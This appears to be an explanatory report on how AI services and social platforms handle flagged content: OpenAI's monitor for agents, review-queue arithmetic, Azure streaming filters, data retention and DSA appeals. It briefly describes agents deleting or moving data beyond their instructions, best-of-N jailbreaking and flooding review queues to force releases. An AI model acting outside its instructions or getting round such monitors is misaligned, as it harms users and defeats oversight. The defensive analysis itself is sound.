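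With Astra, OpenAI also introduced a monitor that looks for agents acting outside their users' instructions, for example by deleting or transferring data without permission. It covers nearly all use of Astra with tools, at what OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls "significant compute cost". The monitor reads the agent's reasoning and actions while the agent keeps working, so it doesn't slow down ordinary jobs. But this also means a harmful action can happen before the monitor reacts, and the monitor may stop a legitimate job when an interruption does the most harm.

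What happens next depends on the product:

- In ChatGPT and Codex, the user may be able to read an explanation, look at what the agent did and decide whether it should continue.
- In the API, a conversation that the monitor has stopped can't resume. OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution* advises developers to give someone a way to review what the agent did.
- Some API requests carry no lasting record that connects them to one conversation. The monitor can send an alert about these but can't pause the agent.

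The same suspicion about the same behavior can therefore lead to a hold, a drop or only a flag. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for developers, says a flag means someone should review the agent's actions, and doesn't prove that the agent or the user did anything wrong. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warns that false alarms may affect long-running jobs, as well as work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. A developer whose agent moves databases through the API should therefore plan for the job to stop halfway, for example by keeping the old database running until the new one is complete.

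### Hours or days: the item joins a queue

A slow hold can still be much better than a drop. For example, if an email filter silently deletes a legitimate message, the sender thinks it arrived and the recipient doesn't know it existed, so neither has any reason to act. If the filter quarantines the message instead, someone can still recover it, as long as they know it is there.

Suppose a filter wrongly catches 1,000 legitimate messages. If recipients get a daily notice and 80% of the messages are released in time to be useful, quarantine saves 800. If nobody gets a notice and only 5% of recipients think to look, it saves 50, and the result for the other 950 is the same as deletion. Unlike deletion, quarantine also carries the risk that a recipient will release a real scam.

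It makes sense to let email recipients release most held messages themselves, because they are the people a scam would hurt and can often recognize a colleague's message in seconds. Most AI filters can't rely on the user in this way. When a filter suspects that a user is asking for help with a weapon, the user may be the attacker, so the service needs its own reviewer to decide whether to release the answer. OpenAI's monitor for agents is more like email quarantine, since the user is the likely victim of an agent that exceeds its instructions.

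AI services can also put a whole account on hold, as OpenAI does when it limits cybersecurity access for up to seven days while it reviews suspicious activity. If an app's developer hasn't attached identifiers to its end users, a hold triggered by one suspicious user can stop the service for everyone else on the app.

### How many reviewers would it take?

Suppose a service gets 10 million requests a day, its filter flags 0.5% of them, and a person needs two minutes to review each one:

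$$10{,}000{,}000 \times 0.005 \times 2 \text{ minutes} = 100{,}000 \text{ minutes} \approx 1{,}667 \text{ hours}$$

If each reviewer spends six hours of a shift reviewing, the service needs about 278 reviewers every day, or about 390 employees working five days a week. At $30 per hour of review, that costs $50,000 a day, or about $18 million a year. Each two-minute review costs a dollar, and a large company could probably afford the total. But a long technical conversation would probably take longer to review, and a reviewer who can judge advanced virology costs far more than $30 an hour.

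An automated second check can reduce the amount of human review. The first stage of Anthropic's auto mode wrongly flags 8.5% of harmless actions, and the second stage reduces this to 0.4%. If five out of six of the 50,000 daily flags are false, as in the earlier example, a second check that worked as well would leave about 2,000 false alarms and at most 8,300 true ones. Reviewing them would take about 340 hours. But the second stage also raised the share of dangerous actions that Anthropic's system missed, from 6.6% to 17%. Some of the hours saved would therefore come from letting through leaks that a reviewer might have caught.

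### What happens when the queue overflows?

A small shortage of reviewers causes a delay that keeps growing. If the service can review only 45,000 of the 50,000 items that arrive each day, the queue grows by 5,000 a day. After 30 days it contains 150,000 items, and a new one waits more than three days. Even a service with some spare capacity recovers slowly from a surge. If it can review 55,000 items a day and arrivals double to 100,000 for one day, it needs another nine days to catch up.

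The service then has to do something about the 5,000 items a day that it can't review. If five out of six are legitimate, its options look like this:

| What the service does | What happens |
|---|---|
| Rejects the extra items | It drops about 4,170 legitimate items a day |
| Releases the extra items | It leaks about 830 harmful items a day |
| Lets everything wait longer | More and more answers arrive too late to be useful, so the hold becomes a drop |
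| Raises the filter's threshold | Fewer items enter the queue, and the harmful ones among the rest leak without a review |
| Tells reviewers to work faster | They make more mistakes of both kinds |

Working slightly faster may be the least harmful of these options for a while. To review all 50,000 items, reviewers would have to cut the time per item from 120 seconds to 108. If their miss rate rose from 5% to 6%, about 80 more harmful items would get through each day, far fewer than if the service released the extra items unread. But managers may repeat the cut every time the queue grows. If reviews become so short that people stop reading, they offer little protection, as the testers who approved commands for Claude Code showed.

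Attackers can also exploit a rule that releases held items after a time limit. Someone who wants one harmful answer could fill the queue with thousands of borderline requests and wait for the limit to pass. Rejecting items at the limit prevents this, but the same flood of requests would then cause the service to drop other people's legitimate work.

A service can limit the damage by first reviewing items that are both urgent and hard to judge, instead of going in order of arrival, because a review helps those items most. It can also decide in advance what happens to items that reach their time limit without a review. It should probably reject a request about modifying a virus, but it can release a rude joke because a mistake there would do little harm.

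## When can a service let suspect content through and flag it?

Reviewing every doubtful item takes many people, and a service may not want to spend their time on minor content such as rude jokes. It can instead deliver that content at once and flag it as suspect. This works best when each item does little harm and the service can identify the user and stop them later. It also requires a person or program to act on the flags.

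### A threat in Azure's filters

Microsoft lets developers on its Azure cloud choose whether a filter blocks the content it detects (filter mode) or delivers it with a label (annotate mode). For hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, Azure reports the category, a severity level and whether it blocked the text.

Developers can also choose when the check happens. With default streaming, Azure collects a chunk of the model's answer, checks it and shows it only if it passes. With asynchronous filtering, the text appears as the model writes it, while the filter checks it in the background. According to Microsoft's *Content streaming*, a warning comes within about 1,000 characters of the forbidden content. Azure then stops the answer, and the developer's application has to remove whatever is already on the screen.

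Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot to draft a letter to a noisy neighbor. The model writes 1,500 characters, and characters 601 to 700 threaten to break the neighbor's arm. What the tenant sees depends on both settings:

| Settings | What the tenant sees | What the application can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Default streaming, filter mode | At most the 600 characters before the threat | Show an error and suggest rewording the request |
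| Default streaming, annotate mode | The whole letter, unless the application withholds the labelled part | Hide the threat before showing it, or add a warning |
| Asynchronous, filter mode | The threat, and possibly the whole letter | Remove the text afterward |
| Asynchronous, annotate mode | The whole letter | Add a warning or remove the text afterward |

In the third row, the letter ends at character 1,500, but the warning can come as late as about character 1,700, so the tenant may have the complete letter before the filter reacts.

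In a real example from Microsoft, a user asks for the lyrics to "Hey Jude", and Azure sends nearly 1,000 characters before the filter recognizes the song. The harm is small, because anyone can find the lyrics online. But Microsoft's commitment to defend customers in copyright disputes might not protect the developer if the filter flags the text late.

Removing text after it has been shown does more to protect people who didn't want to see it than to stop people who did. At 50 tokens a second, a model writes 1,000 characters in about five seconds, which is too fast for most people to read, but a simple program can save all of it. A developer who wants the harmful text can also leave out the code that removes it.

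Some developers choose asynchronous filtering for reasons unrelated to risk. AI SDK's troubleshooting guide *Azure OpenAI Slow to Stream* includes other users' advice to switch to the asynchronous filter when Azure's answers arrive slowly and in big chunks. The switch makes the chatbot feel faster, but programmers may not realize that it also lets the chatbot's users see text before the filter has checked it.

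Microsoft's *Content filtering*, an older guide, says developers need the company's approval to make the main harm filters annotate content without blocking it. Microsoft doesn't offer this mode for agents, so a control that detects a risk also blocks the content. Microsoft doesn't give a reason, but an agent could act on harmful text before anyone reads the annotation.

### Harm that builds up

In the cost comparison earlier, allow-and-flag was attractive when later action could prevent a large share $s$ of the harm. That share depends on how the harm happens. Suppose a scammer uses an AI service to write 100 scam messages a day for 30 days, and each message does the same amount of harm. The service delivers the messages and flags them, then closes the account once someone has looked at the flags:

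| Time until the service acts | Messages already written | Share of the harm prevented |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 4 | 99.9% |
| 1 day | 100 | 97% |
| 1 week | 700 | 77% |
| 30 days | 3,000 | 0% |

Even after a week's delay, most of the benefit remains. Spam, insults and fake reviews are similar, because no single item matters much and the service can stop the rest.

By contrast, the first answer that gives a working method for making a nerve agent does all the harm, so $s$ is zero even if the service closes the account a minute later. At most, flagging might help the police find the person.

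The table's figures also depend on the scammer not returning after a ban. If opening a new account takes five minutes and requires only an email address, the scammer can write nearly all 3,000 messages despite being banned every day. Flagging therefore works better when an account is hard to replace, such as one belonging to a company with a contract or a person with a verified identity.

### How weak evidence adds up

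Several flags on one account are much better evidence of misuse than a single flag. Suppose a service has 100,000 users, 100 of whom are scammers. Each scammer sends 20 harmful requests a month, and each of the other users sends 200 legitimate ones. A mediocre filter flags half of the harmful requests and 0.5% of the legitimate ones.

In a month, the filter produces about 1,000 true flags and 99,900 false ones. Suppose reviewers look only at accounts with at least five flags. If the filter's mistakes are independent, 99.4% of the scammers have that many, compared with 0.35% of the other users. The reviewers then have about 450 accounts to check instead of roughly 101,000 flags, and those accounts include almost every scammer, even though the filter misses half of what scammers write.

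About 350 of those 450 accounts still belong to innocent people, so someone should read the conversations before any account is suspended. When a developer has attached identifiers to its end users, OpenAI removes a user's cybersecurity access only after human review and warnings. A warning takes an innocent user a few seconds to read, and it may stop someone who was casually attempting misuse.

The method is much less fair to specialists. If the filter flags 5% of a security researcher's legitimate requests, the researcher has about a 97% chance of reaching five flags in a month. Reviewers could compare the researcher with other security researchers instead of with the average user, but they would need to know the researcher's job.

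### What flags teach about a filter's errors

A bank that refuses a loan never finds out whether the applicant would have repaid it. Filters have the same problem when they drop a request. Suppose someone asks how to open a lock without the key. If the service answers, the next question may be about a rusty padlock on a garden shed, or about how to tell when the neighbors are on vacation. If the service drops the request, the next message will probably be a complaint about the filter, which gives little evidence of why the person asked.

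A reviewer can still read a dropped request and guess whether it was legitimate. This is easy for a question about killing a Python process but hard for dual-use requests. Letting the conversation continue gives the reviewer more evidence.

A service can measure its filter by delivering a small random share of flagged items while still blocking the rest. In the earlier review queue example, the filter raised 50,000 flags a day, and five out of six were false. If the service delivered a random 1% of the flagged items and reviewed what followed, it would have 500 cases after one day, enough to estimate the share of false flags to within about three percentage points. About 83 harmful items would get through each day, which a service might accept for insults but not for weapons. For more dangerous topics, a company can test a new filter in the background while its old one keeps blocking. This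 is called a shadow deployment, and it is a form of allow-and-flag.

Ordinary reviews also produce evidence about a filter's mistakes. At Microsoft, the employees who look at flagged content either confirm the filter's classification or correct it, so the company could count the corrections to learn how often the flags it reviewed were wrong. Microsoft has agreed that nobody there will review the content of some customers with confidential data. It warns that detection of abuse may then be less accurate, but doesn't say by how much.

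A service can't estimate how much harmful content its filter misses from flagged traffic alone, so it also has to check some of the traffic that seemed harmless. Under one of its data arrangements, OpenAI may keep a sample of requests, in addition to the flagged ones, for automated safety review.

### Flagging depends on records

To compare this week's requests with last week's, a service has to keep some record of last week's. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which may contain prompts and answers, for up to 30 days. Approved business customers can choose zero data retention, which leaves their content out of these logs. Even then, if a classifier flags an image as possible sexual abuse of children, OpenAI keeps it for manual review.

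OpenAI's cybersecurity safeguards treat customers differently depending on whether OpenAI retains their data. If it does, a customer temporarily loses access to the model when suspicious activity passes a certain threshold. Customers with zero retention can lose access in the same way, but OpenAI also blocks any of their individual requests that look suspicious.

The likely reason is that the existing checks for zero-retention customers look at each interaction separately, as OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains. A service that can't review an interaction later has to decide immediately whether to block it. So a hospital that chooses zero retention to protect its patients probably also gets more false positives.

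A service can do some flagging without keeping any text. OpenAI can still act when a zero-retention customer passes the threshold, so it presumably keeps a count of suspicious requests. But a count doesn't show whether the flags were right. It also misses an attacker who splits a task into harmless-looking pieces, because none of the pieces sets off the filter.

Anthropic made a similar argument when it launched Fable 5 in June 2026 and required business customers to let it keep their data for 30 days. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of "best-of-N" jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping that one works. Each variation may look like an odd question, but together they are obviously an attack. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, also from Anthropic, adds the case of a thief using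 a company's stolen login, which is hard to detect unless someone can see that the account is being used unusually.

### What the records cost in privacy

The drawback is that the service stores a great deal of innocent material. In the earlier example, 100 of every million requests are harmful. At that rate, a service with a million requests a day would hold 30 million requests at any time, of which only about 3,000 would be harmful. Any of the stored requests could end up in a data breach or a court case.

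Anthropic tries to limit the risk. By default, none of its staff can read the stored conversations. When a system flags one, only a small group of approved reviewers may open it, and each access is recorded in a log that the reviewers can't change. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its safety systems have flagged it or the law requires keeping it.

Many customers found this unacceptable anyway. Some handle confidential legal documents or drug safety reports, and strict rules govern who may see them. Anthropic dropped its data retention requirement less than three months after the launch, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. OpenAI had announced its own alternative the month before.

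Both alternatives let customers keep the records in storage they control, while automated systems search them for patterns of misuse. They differ in who learns about a flag. OpenAI receives the type of suspected activity and its severity, but not the text. The customer gets the full alert and can share the content if it wants to appeal. Anthropic sends flags directly to the customer, whose own staff handle them. Anthropic's version was due to arrive in phases from fall 2026. In the meantime, Anthropic offers eligible organizations temporary zero retention, with the real-time filters still running, according to its *Covered Models*.

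Sending flags only to the customer suits a bank that wants to catch a thief using an employee's account. It is less reassuring when the customer is the attacker, because the flag would tell the attacker what to change. Security teams at regulated firms also now have to staff the queue of alerts themselves, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out. A large bank probably already has people who do this, but a small clinic may not.

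A service could also keep only what its filter flags. OpenAI reserves the right to do this with some zero-retention customers when it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks, and its staff may then read the flagged content. In the example above, the filter flagged 595 of every million requests, so the service would hold about 18,000 items instead of 30 million. Keeping only flagged content seems enough for spam or harassment. The argument for keeping everything is strongest when a model could help with a serious attack spread over many innocent-looking requests.

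### Alerts instead of automatic stops

OpenAI's monitor for agents also depends on records. If it can't connect a request to a particular conversation, it can only send an alert. In the Responses API, one of the company's interfaces for developers, OpenAI can make that connection only if the developer's software uses certain features that preserve context between requests. The monitor doesn't cover another interface, Chat Completions, although other safety checks still apply there.

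A developer may end up with alerts instead of automatic stopping because of a technical choice made months earlier. An alert is probably enough for an agent that sorts vacation photos. An agent that can delete customer accounts needs automatic stopping, and its developer has to check that the software uses the features this requires, because setting up alerts doesn't turn it on.

The alert contains little information. Suppose an agent starts deleting old customer files at 3:00 a.m. and finishes at 3:01, and the alert arrives at 3:02. The first message contains only an identification number, which the developer's software uses to fetch the details. Those details include a category of concern and sometimes a reason, which can be blank, for example when the customer has zero retention. They also show whether OpenAI registered a block, but OpenAI warns that a registered block doesn't prove the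 agent stopped. The developer needs its own records to find out which files the agent deleted, and a backup to restore them.

When a request uses zero retention, OpenAI can't explain in detail why the monitor stopped a conversation, and the user can't resume it.

### How quickly does anyone act on a flag?

Companies publish very little about how quickly they review flagged content. Microsoft and Anthropic both describe who may read flagged conversations and how they control access, but neither says how soon someone will read them. Microsoft uses AI models for most of its reviews and adds people when necessary, so it may review some flags within seconds. Without published times, customers can't tell whether a typical flag waits an hour or a week. In the scam example, review after an hour prevented nearly all the harm, while review after a week prevented about three quarters of it.

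In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI reviewed and banned the account in the same month its system flagged it, according to O'Leary, so speed wasn't the main problem. About a dozen employees debated what to do, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by The Standard. The flag reached people who took it seriously, but the company still didn't tell the police.

In a lawsuit reported by Tech Policy Press, the family of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, alleges that OpenAI failed to act after its system flagged 377 messages in his ChatGPT conversations for self-harm. The complaint says the system scored 181 of them above 50% and 23 above 90%. It also says OpenAI could have stopped the conversations, directed Raine to sources of help or passed the messages to a human reviewer, but never stopped the conversations. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who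 Died by Suicide* adds that the company allegedly did use this technology to block requests for copyrighted material.

These are the family's claims, but they show why a service has to decide in advance what it will do when a message is flagged. Dropping every message about suicide could also do harm, since some people in distress may have nobody else to talk to. Allow-and-flag lets the conversation continue while the service offers a crisis line or brings in a trained person. With 23 messages scoring above 90%, a rule that required human review after the third would have given a reviewer the chance to prevent or respond to the other 20.

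## How well do appeals repair mistakes on social media platforms?

Social media platforms were automatically removing content, and restoring some of it, long before AI companies ran safety filters. In the first two years of the Digital Services Act (DSA), an EU law on online platforms, users contested 165 million moderation decisions and the platforms reversed about 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Appeals can thus undo many millions of mistakes, but the figures don't show how many mistakes nobody contested or how many reversals came too late to matter.

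A platform's filter usually acts on something the user made, such as a photo or a whole account, which is usually harder to replace than a chatbot's answer.

### Three chances to put a mistake right

The DSA gives a user in the EU three steps:

1. Under Article 17, a platform that removes a post or suspends an account has to give the user a statement of reasons. This names the rule and the facts behind the decision, explains any use of automation and tells the user how to appeal.
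2. Under Article 20, the user has at least six months to complain to the platform, free of charge. Qualified staff have to supervise the outcome, and the platform may not leave it to automation alone.
3. Under Article 21, the user can take the dispute to an independent body that a national regulator has certified. The platform has to engage in good faith, but the body's decision does not bind it.

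People who report harmful content can use the last two steps as well, if the platform decides to leave the content up.

Appeals can correct mistaken removals. In December 2025, a Czech photographer contested Facebook's removal of an artistic nude, in which the nipples were blurred as Meta's rules require. An outside body found that the photo should return with access limited to adults, and Meta restored it in March 2026. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* for the year to March 2026 describes the case.

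An appeal depends on the reason the platform gives for its decision, because a user who gets a vague reason has little to argue against. Platforms send a copy of each statement of reasons, without personal details, to a public database. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, collected 630 million of these statements from eight large platforms for the second half of 2025. Earlier studies they review found that platforms often gave generic grounds and cited their terms of service without naming the exact provision. This omission matters because 99% of moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 enforced the platforms' own terms rather than the law.

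In October 2025, the European Commission reached the preliminary view that Facebook and Instagram users could not explain their appeals or supply evidence. If a filter removes a photo that teaches women to check for breast cancer and the user can't explain its purpose, whoever reviews the appeal sees only what the filter saw and will probably make the same decision.

Meta promised to fix this, and the Commission made its promises legally binding on November 30, 2026. Meta has four months to add a text box and let users attach up to three files (*EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation*, The Brussels Times, 2026). The promises spared Meta a possible fine, but Ströbele Romero (2026) points out in *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach* that they do not solve the problem of unjustified account suspensions.

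### Winning by default

Appeals Centre Europe, which reviews cases in Dublin, is one of the certified outside bodies. It charges users nothing and covers platforms including Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube. In the year to March 2026 it received more than 24,000 disputes, of which about 12,400 were eligible. The rest concerned matters it doesn't handle, such as hacked accounts, or lacked information. It issued 10,285 decisions:

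| Outcome | Decisions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the platform after seeing the content | 1,193 | 12% |
| Disagreed with the platform after seeing the content | 1,714 | 17% |
| Ruled for the user by default | 7,378 | 72% |

A default ruling means that the platform did not send the content within 30 days, so nobody outside the company could judge whether it had made a mistake. The Appeals Centre can follow a link to check a post that is still online, but not one that the platform has removed.

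When reviewers did see the content, they disagreed with the platform 59% of the time. They reversed 52% of the appealed removals they reviewed (nearly 600 cases) and 63% of the appealed decisions to leave content up (more than 2,100 cases).

The system hardly worked for suspended accounts. Users sent the Appeals Centre more than 5,000 eligible disputes about them, but it could review fewer than 150, of which it overturned 35%. Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 cases, or about 2%. Platforms sometimes replied that they could not find the post that had led to the suspension, or sent only the text from the user's profile. Some also argued, wrongly in the Appeals Centre's view, that Article 21 did not cover suspensions for repeated violations.

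The user then gets a ruling in their favor but often gets nothing else. The Appeals Centre can't explain in the ruling why the platform was wrong, and the platform doesn't have to follow it. Every week, the Centre hears from people who feel let down by this. It can't say how often platforms carry out its decisions, because they don't report this consistently.

Appeals Centre Europe's next figures, for the year to September 2026, are no better on this point. The centre asked Google for more than 850 pieces of content and received two (*Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media*, 2026).

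Making a decision reversible therefore includes keeping the evidence. If a platform deletes the offending post along with the account, or can't find the post again, the mistake is permanent in practice, even if the platform offers an appeal.

### Why an overturn rate is not an error rate

The share of decisions that platforms get wrong could be far lower or higher than the 30% in the Commission's figures, because the people who appeal aren't a random sample.

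Suppose a filter removes 1,000,000 posts, 50,000 of them wrongly, so its error rate is 5%. People whose posts broke no rule are more likely to appeal than people who know that theirs did. Reviewers then correct most of the mistakes and make a few of their own:

| | Wrongly removed | Rightly removed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts removed | 50,000 | 950,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Appeals | 5,000 (10%) | 9,500 (1%) | 14,500 |
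| Reversals | 4,500 (90% of appeals) | 475 (5% of appeals) | 4,975 |

The overturn rate is 4,975 / 14,500, or 34%, almost seven times the error rate. But the appeals repaired only 4,500 of 50,000 mistakes, or 9%. Someone who knew only the overturn rate would greatly overestimate both how often the filter makes mistakes and what share of them appeals repair.

Now suppose that rule-breakers learn that appealing is free and 4% of them try it instead of 1%. They send 38,000 appeals and win 1,900. The overturn rate falls to about 15%, although the filter has made the same mistakes. Careless reviewers can also lower the overturn rate. A platform that rejects every appeal has an overturn rate of zero, however bad its filter is.

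Most users don't appeal. The Commission's 165 million contested decisions average about 41 million per half-year, while Trujillo and colleagues collected 630 million statements of reasons for one half-year. On that basis, users contested roughly 6.5% of decisions and platforms reversed about 2%. The comparison is rough because the two figures cover different periods and probably different sets of platforms. Nobody knows how many of the uncontested decisions were mistakes.

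The disputes that reach an outside body are even less typical. Three organizations that campaign against hate speech or for better media coverage brought more than 1,000 of the disputes the Appeals Centre reviewed about content that platforms had left up, probably close to half of them. Such groups know the rules and have reason to choose clear cases. The Appeals Centre sided with one of them, the Slovak association digiQ, 84% of the time.

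The overturn rate also depends on which topics people dispute. In the year to September 2026, the Appeals Centre's overturn rate rose to 74%, from 59% in its previous report. Platforms may have become worse, but disputes about scams also became much more common. In the earlier report, the Appeals Centre overturned 80% of decisions to leave up suspected scams and 31% of decisions to leave up suspected misinformation. With equal numbers of each, the combined rate would be about 56%. With nine scam disputes for every misinformation dispute, it would be about 75%, even if the platforms handled both topics as well as before.

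Default rulings can distort the figure further. Counting them as reversals raises the share of decisions that Appeals Centre Europe overturned in the year to March 2026 from 59% to 88%. An announcement of its first report, reposted in Tech Buzz Ireland as *Appeals Centre Europe’s First Transparency Report Shines Light on Social Media Mistakes*, said that more than three-quarters of its rulings had gone against the platforms. The announcement explained that this included cases in which the platform had sent nothing, but a reader who remembers only the headline number will take it for a measure of bad moderation, when it mostly reflects missing evidence.

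To learn its real error rate, a platform would have to review a random sample of removals, whether or not anyone had appealed.

### Banned accounts

A wrongful ban does more harm than the wrongful removal of a post because the user loses everything in the account at once. In June 2026 the Oversight Board, an independent body that Meta set up to review its moderation, published the first detailed outside review of how Meta bans people. *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026) concerns an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers that had posted images of a female journalist with a bullseye over her face. The Board agreed that Meta was right to ban the account permanently but found serious faults in the process.

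One was the lack of any penalty between mild and total. Meta never temporarily suspends Instagram accounts for breaking its rules. It only stops them from broadcasting live, which many people don't do. It had done this to this account ten times, seven of them for 30 days, but the threats were in ordinary posts. The Board suggested a read-only period, when the user can see the account but not post. If such a suspension is a mistake, Meta can lift it and the user still has their photos, messages and followers.

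The rules were also hard to find and sometimes contradicted each other. According to one Meta page, users might lose the ability to create content for 30 days after five strikes (recorded violations), while another page put the threshold at ten.

The Board received more than 750 usable public comments, mostly from people who didn't understand why Meta had banned them or thought the reason was wrong. Many said Meta had accused them of posting child sexual exploitation material when they had posted nothing like it. Some said Meta rejected their appeals within moments. These are unverified accounts from people who chose to write in, so they can't show how common wrongful bans are. The Board concluded from them that an appeal achieves nothing if it runs the same information through the same automated process. It wants companies to let users explain themselves in writing and to prioritize human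 review of doubtful cases, especially when a single violation is enough for a ban.

In *Accounts Pilot Case Upholds Meta's Decision But Shows Critical Improvements Needed*, Board member McConnell says Meta disables billions of accounts a year. Most of these are presumably fake accounts whose creators never appeal, which makes an honest user's case harder to notice. Even a tiny error rate would affect many people. If Meta disabled two billion accounts and one in 10,000 was a mistake, 200,000 people would lose their accounts.

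*Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) retells several cases that The New York Times investigated, including that of Camille Hanson and her husband, who taught English to nearly a million followers on Facebook and Instagram. In March 2026, Meta flagged their accounts for deletion, citing its rules on fraud and deception. They appealed, and a week later Meta refused and told them, "You cannot request another review of this decision." The couple run their business from Portugal, so the DSA entitles them to ask an outside body for another review. But since Meta supplied the content in only about 2% of such cases, they would probably have won by default but stayed banned.

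Hackers took over the accounts of Athenia Rodney, who runs the group JuneteenthNY, and Meta then banned them over alleged child exploitation material. She sent identity documents, complained to a US regulator and wrote to Meta employees on LinkedIn, but made no progress until a newspaper intervened. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let humans review appeals.

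Meta disputes that automation is to blame. It told the newspaper that its new AI tools make 13% fewer mistakes than its human staff and catch 10% more violations, and that its older tools had banned the five accounts in the article. If both figures are right, the new tools are better for users and for the people they might harm. But the tools would still make 87,000 mistakes where staff would have made 100,000, and every user affected would need an appeal that works. In March, Meta promised that people would keep the lead role in critical decisions, such as appeals against suspensions, according to Notebookcheck. The banned users say they received rejections that identified no specific post and had no way to ask anyone to look again.

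Making accounts easier to recover can help thieves who falsely claim to own them. In May, hackers used Meta's AI customer-service chatbot to attack 34,000 Instagram accounts. Some of the proof of ownership that frustrates honest users also protects them from theft.

The Oversight Board's *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (2026), published on December 2, announces another ban case. In February, Meta permanently disabled an Instagram account whose profile picture showed leaders of the Iron Guard, a Romanian fascist movement, and whose name included a racial slur. The account had posted nothing else. Two users reported it, and a human reviewer made the decision. Meta treated the picture as a sign of the account's purpose. If the same image had appeared in an ordinary post, Meta would only have removed the image. The Board will consider how much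 a company can infer from a profile alone. The account's owner never appealed, so no overturn rate would include this ban, whatever the Board decides.

### Reversals that come too late

In the best-known case of a lasting loss, reported by The New York Times in 2022, Google closed the accounts of two fathers who had photographed their young sons' genitals because a doctor needed to see a medical problem. Google's systems had flagged the photos as child sexual abuse material. The police also investigated both men.

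The police cleared both fathers. One of them, a man in San Francisco, sent Google the police report, but Google still refused to restore his account. He had lost years of email and photos, as well as his phone number, because Google was his phone company. The investigator couldn't reach him by phone or email to tell him the case was closed. The other father was buying a house and needed his email for the paperwork.

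The police could establish that neither man had committed a crime, but they couldn't order Google to restore the accounts. Even if Google had restored them months later, the father buying a house would still have been without his email when he needed it.

How much a late reversal saves depends on how quickly the content loses value. Suppose a post loses half of its remaining value every $h$ days. If the platform restores it after $t$ days, the share of its value left is

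$$2^{-t/h}$$

Compare a news post that loses half its value each day with a cooking lesson that takes 180 days to do so. The last row uses the 65 days that Appeals Centre Europe took on average to issue a decision in the year to March 2026:

| Platform restores the post after | News post | Cooking lesson |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 97% | Over 99% |
| 1 day | 50% | Over 99% |
| 1 week | 0.8% | 97% |
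| 65 days | Practically nothing | 78% |

An outside appeal can therefore restore a cooking lesson while it is still useful, but a news report will be out of date by then. If a platform removes a campaign post two weeks before an election, an average decision would come about seven weeks after the vote. The Appeals Centre has since shortened its average by two weeks, which is still too slow for the news report or the campaign post.

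The loss from a suspended account instead grows each day. A bakery that earns $200 a day from Instagram orders loses $13,000 over 65 days, and restoring the account doesn't refund the money. The suspension may also come when the owner most needs the account. CTV News' *Albertans among users frustrated over suspended Instagram accounts* describes a DJ who was locked out during the summer, his busiest season, and couldn't promote himself while he played at festivals.

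Even a very fast reversal can come too late. On October 17, 2026, thousands of "No Kings" protests against President Trump took place across the United States. At about 1:30 p.m. Eastern time, Meta took the organizers' Instagram account offline. It restored the account after about 90 minutes, but the group couldn't post again until after 5 p.m. (Legum, 2026, *Meta shuts down "No Kings" account during major anti-Trump protest*). This was far faster than most appeals, yet the group had lost its largest channel at the height of the event.

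Meta apologized and first said that very frequent posting, sharing or commenting could trigger its automated systems. The group replied that it had posted only a handful of times in the previous 24 hours. Meta then said that its security systems had detected an AI tool reading profiles and posts in intense bursts. The organizers couldn't have avoided the suspension by posting, sharing or commenting less, which is one reason an accurate statement of reasons matters even after a platform reverses its decision.

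For time-critical accounts, checking before acting is better than repairing the damage afterward. Meta's cross-check program guarantees human review before Meta penalizes certain important accounts. The Oversight Board (2026) asked why No Kings wasn't in the program, and warned that wrongful removals before an election can have an "irreversible chill" on political participation. The Board also criticized Meta for restricting the advertising accounts of Brazil's president, Lula da Silva, during an election campaign.

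Cross-check can't cover everyone, and a small group unknown to Meta may depend just as much on one day's posts. Ströbele Romero (2026) reports in *Metas Willkür unterworfen* that Meta has suspended organizations and individuals without giving clear reasons. The suspensions often hit queer and progressive accounts, and critics accuse the company of censorship.

### Scale, speed and harmful content left up

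The platforms' main defense is that they have to make too many decisions for people to check each one first, and the data support this. The eight platforms that Trujillo and colleagues studied reported about 3.4 million decisions a day. Checking them all would take about 19,000 reviewers a day at the pace assumed earlier for an AI service's review queue.

The defense is weaker for appeals. The 165 million contested decisions amount to about 226,000 a day across all the platforms. At the same pace, about 1,260 reviewers could look at every one. More people, including spammers, would probably appeal if they knew a person would read their appeals, so the platforms would need more reviewers than that. Still, companies of this size could afford to have a person review appeals against bans, even if they left minor removals to automation.

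Speed is the better argument for acting first. A scam or a threat can do most of its damage while a reviewer is still considering it, and taking it down later doesn't return the victim's money. Meta told the Oversight Board that judging dangerous accounts case by case lets it respond swiftly, but in the June case it failed to review the bullseye posts promptly. The journalist had to complain through employees she knew, who escalated her complaint twice. Meta removed only a post that insulted her after the first review, and didn't identify the threats until the second. The Board noted that a victim without such contacts would have had no recourse.

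Appeals Centre Europe's cases also contain many examples of harmful content that platforms wrongly left up. These are its overturn rates in both directions, for cases in which it saw the content:

| Topic | Platform removed it | Platform left it up |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted goods and services | 65% of 100 | 0% of 19 |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 48% of 229 | 61% of 18 |
| Fraud and scams | 58% of 33 | 80% of 45 |
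| Violence and crime | 60% of 20 | 75% of 183 |
| Hate speech | 45% of 77 | 70% of 1,433 |

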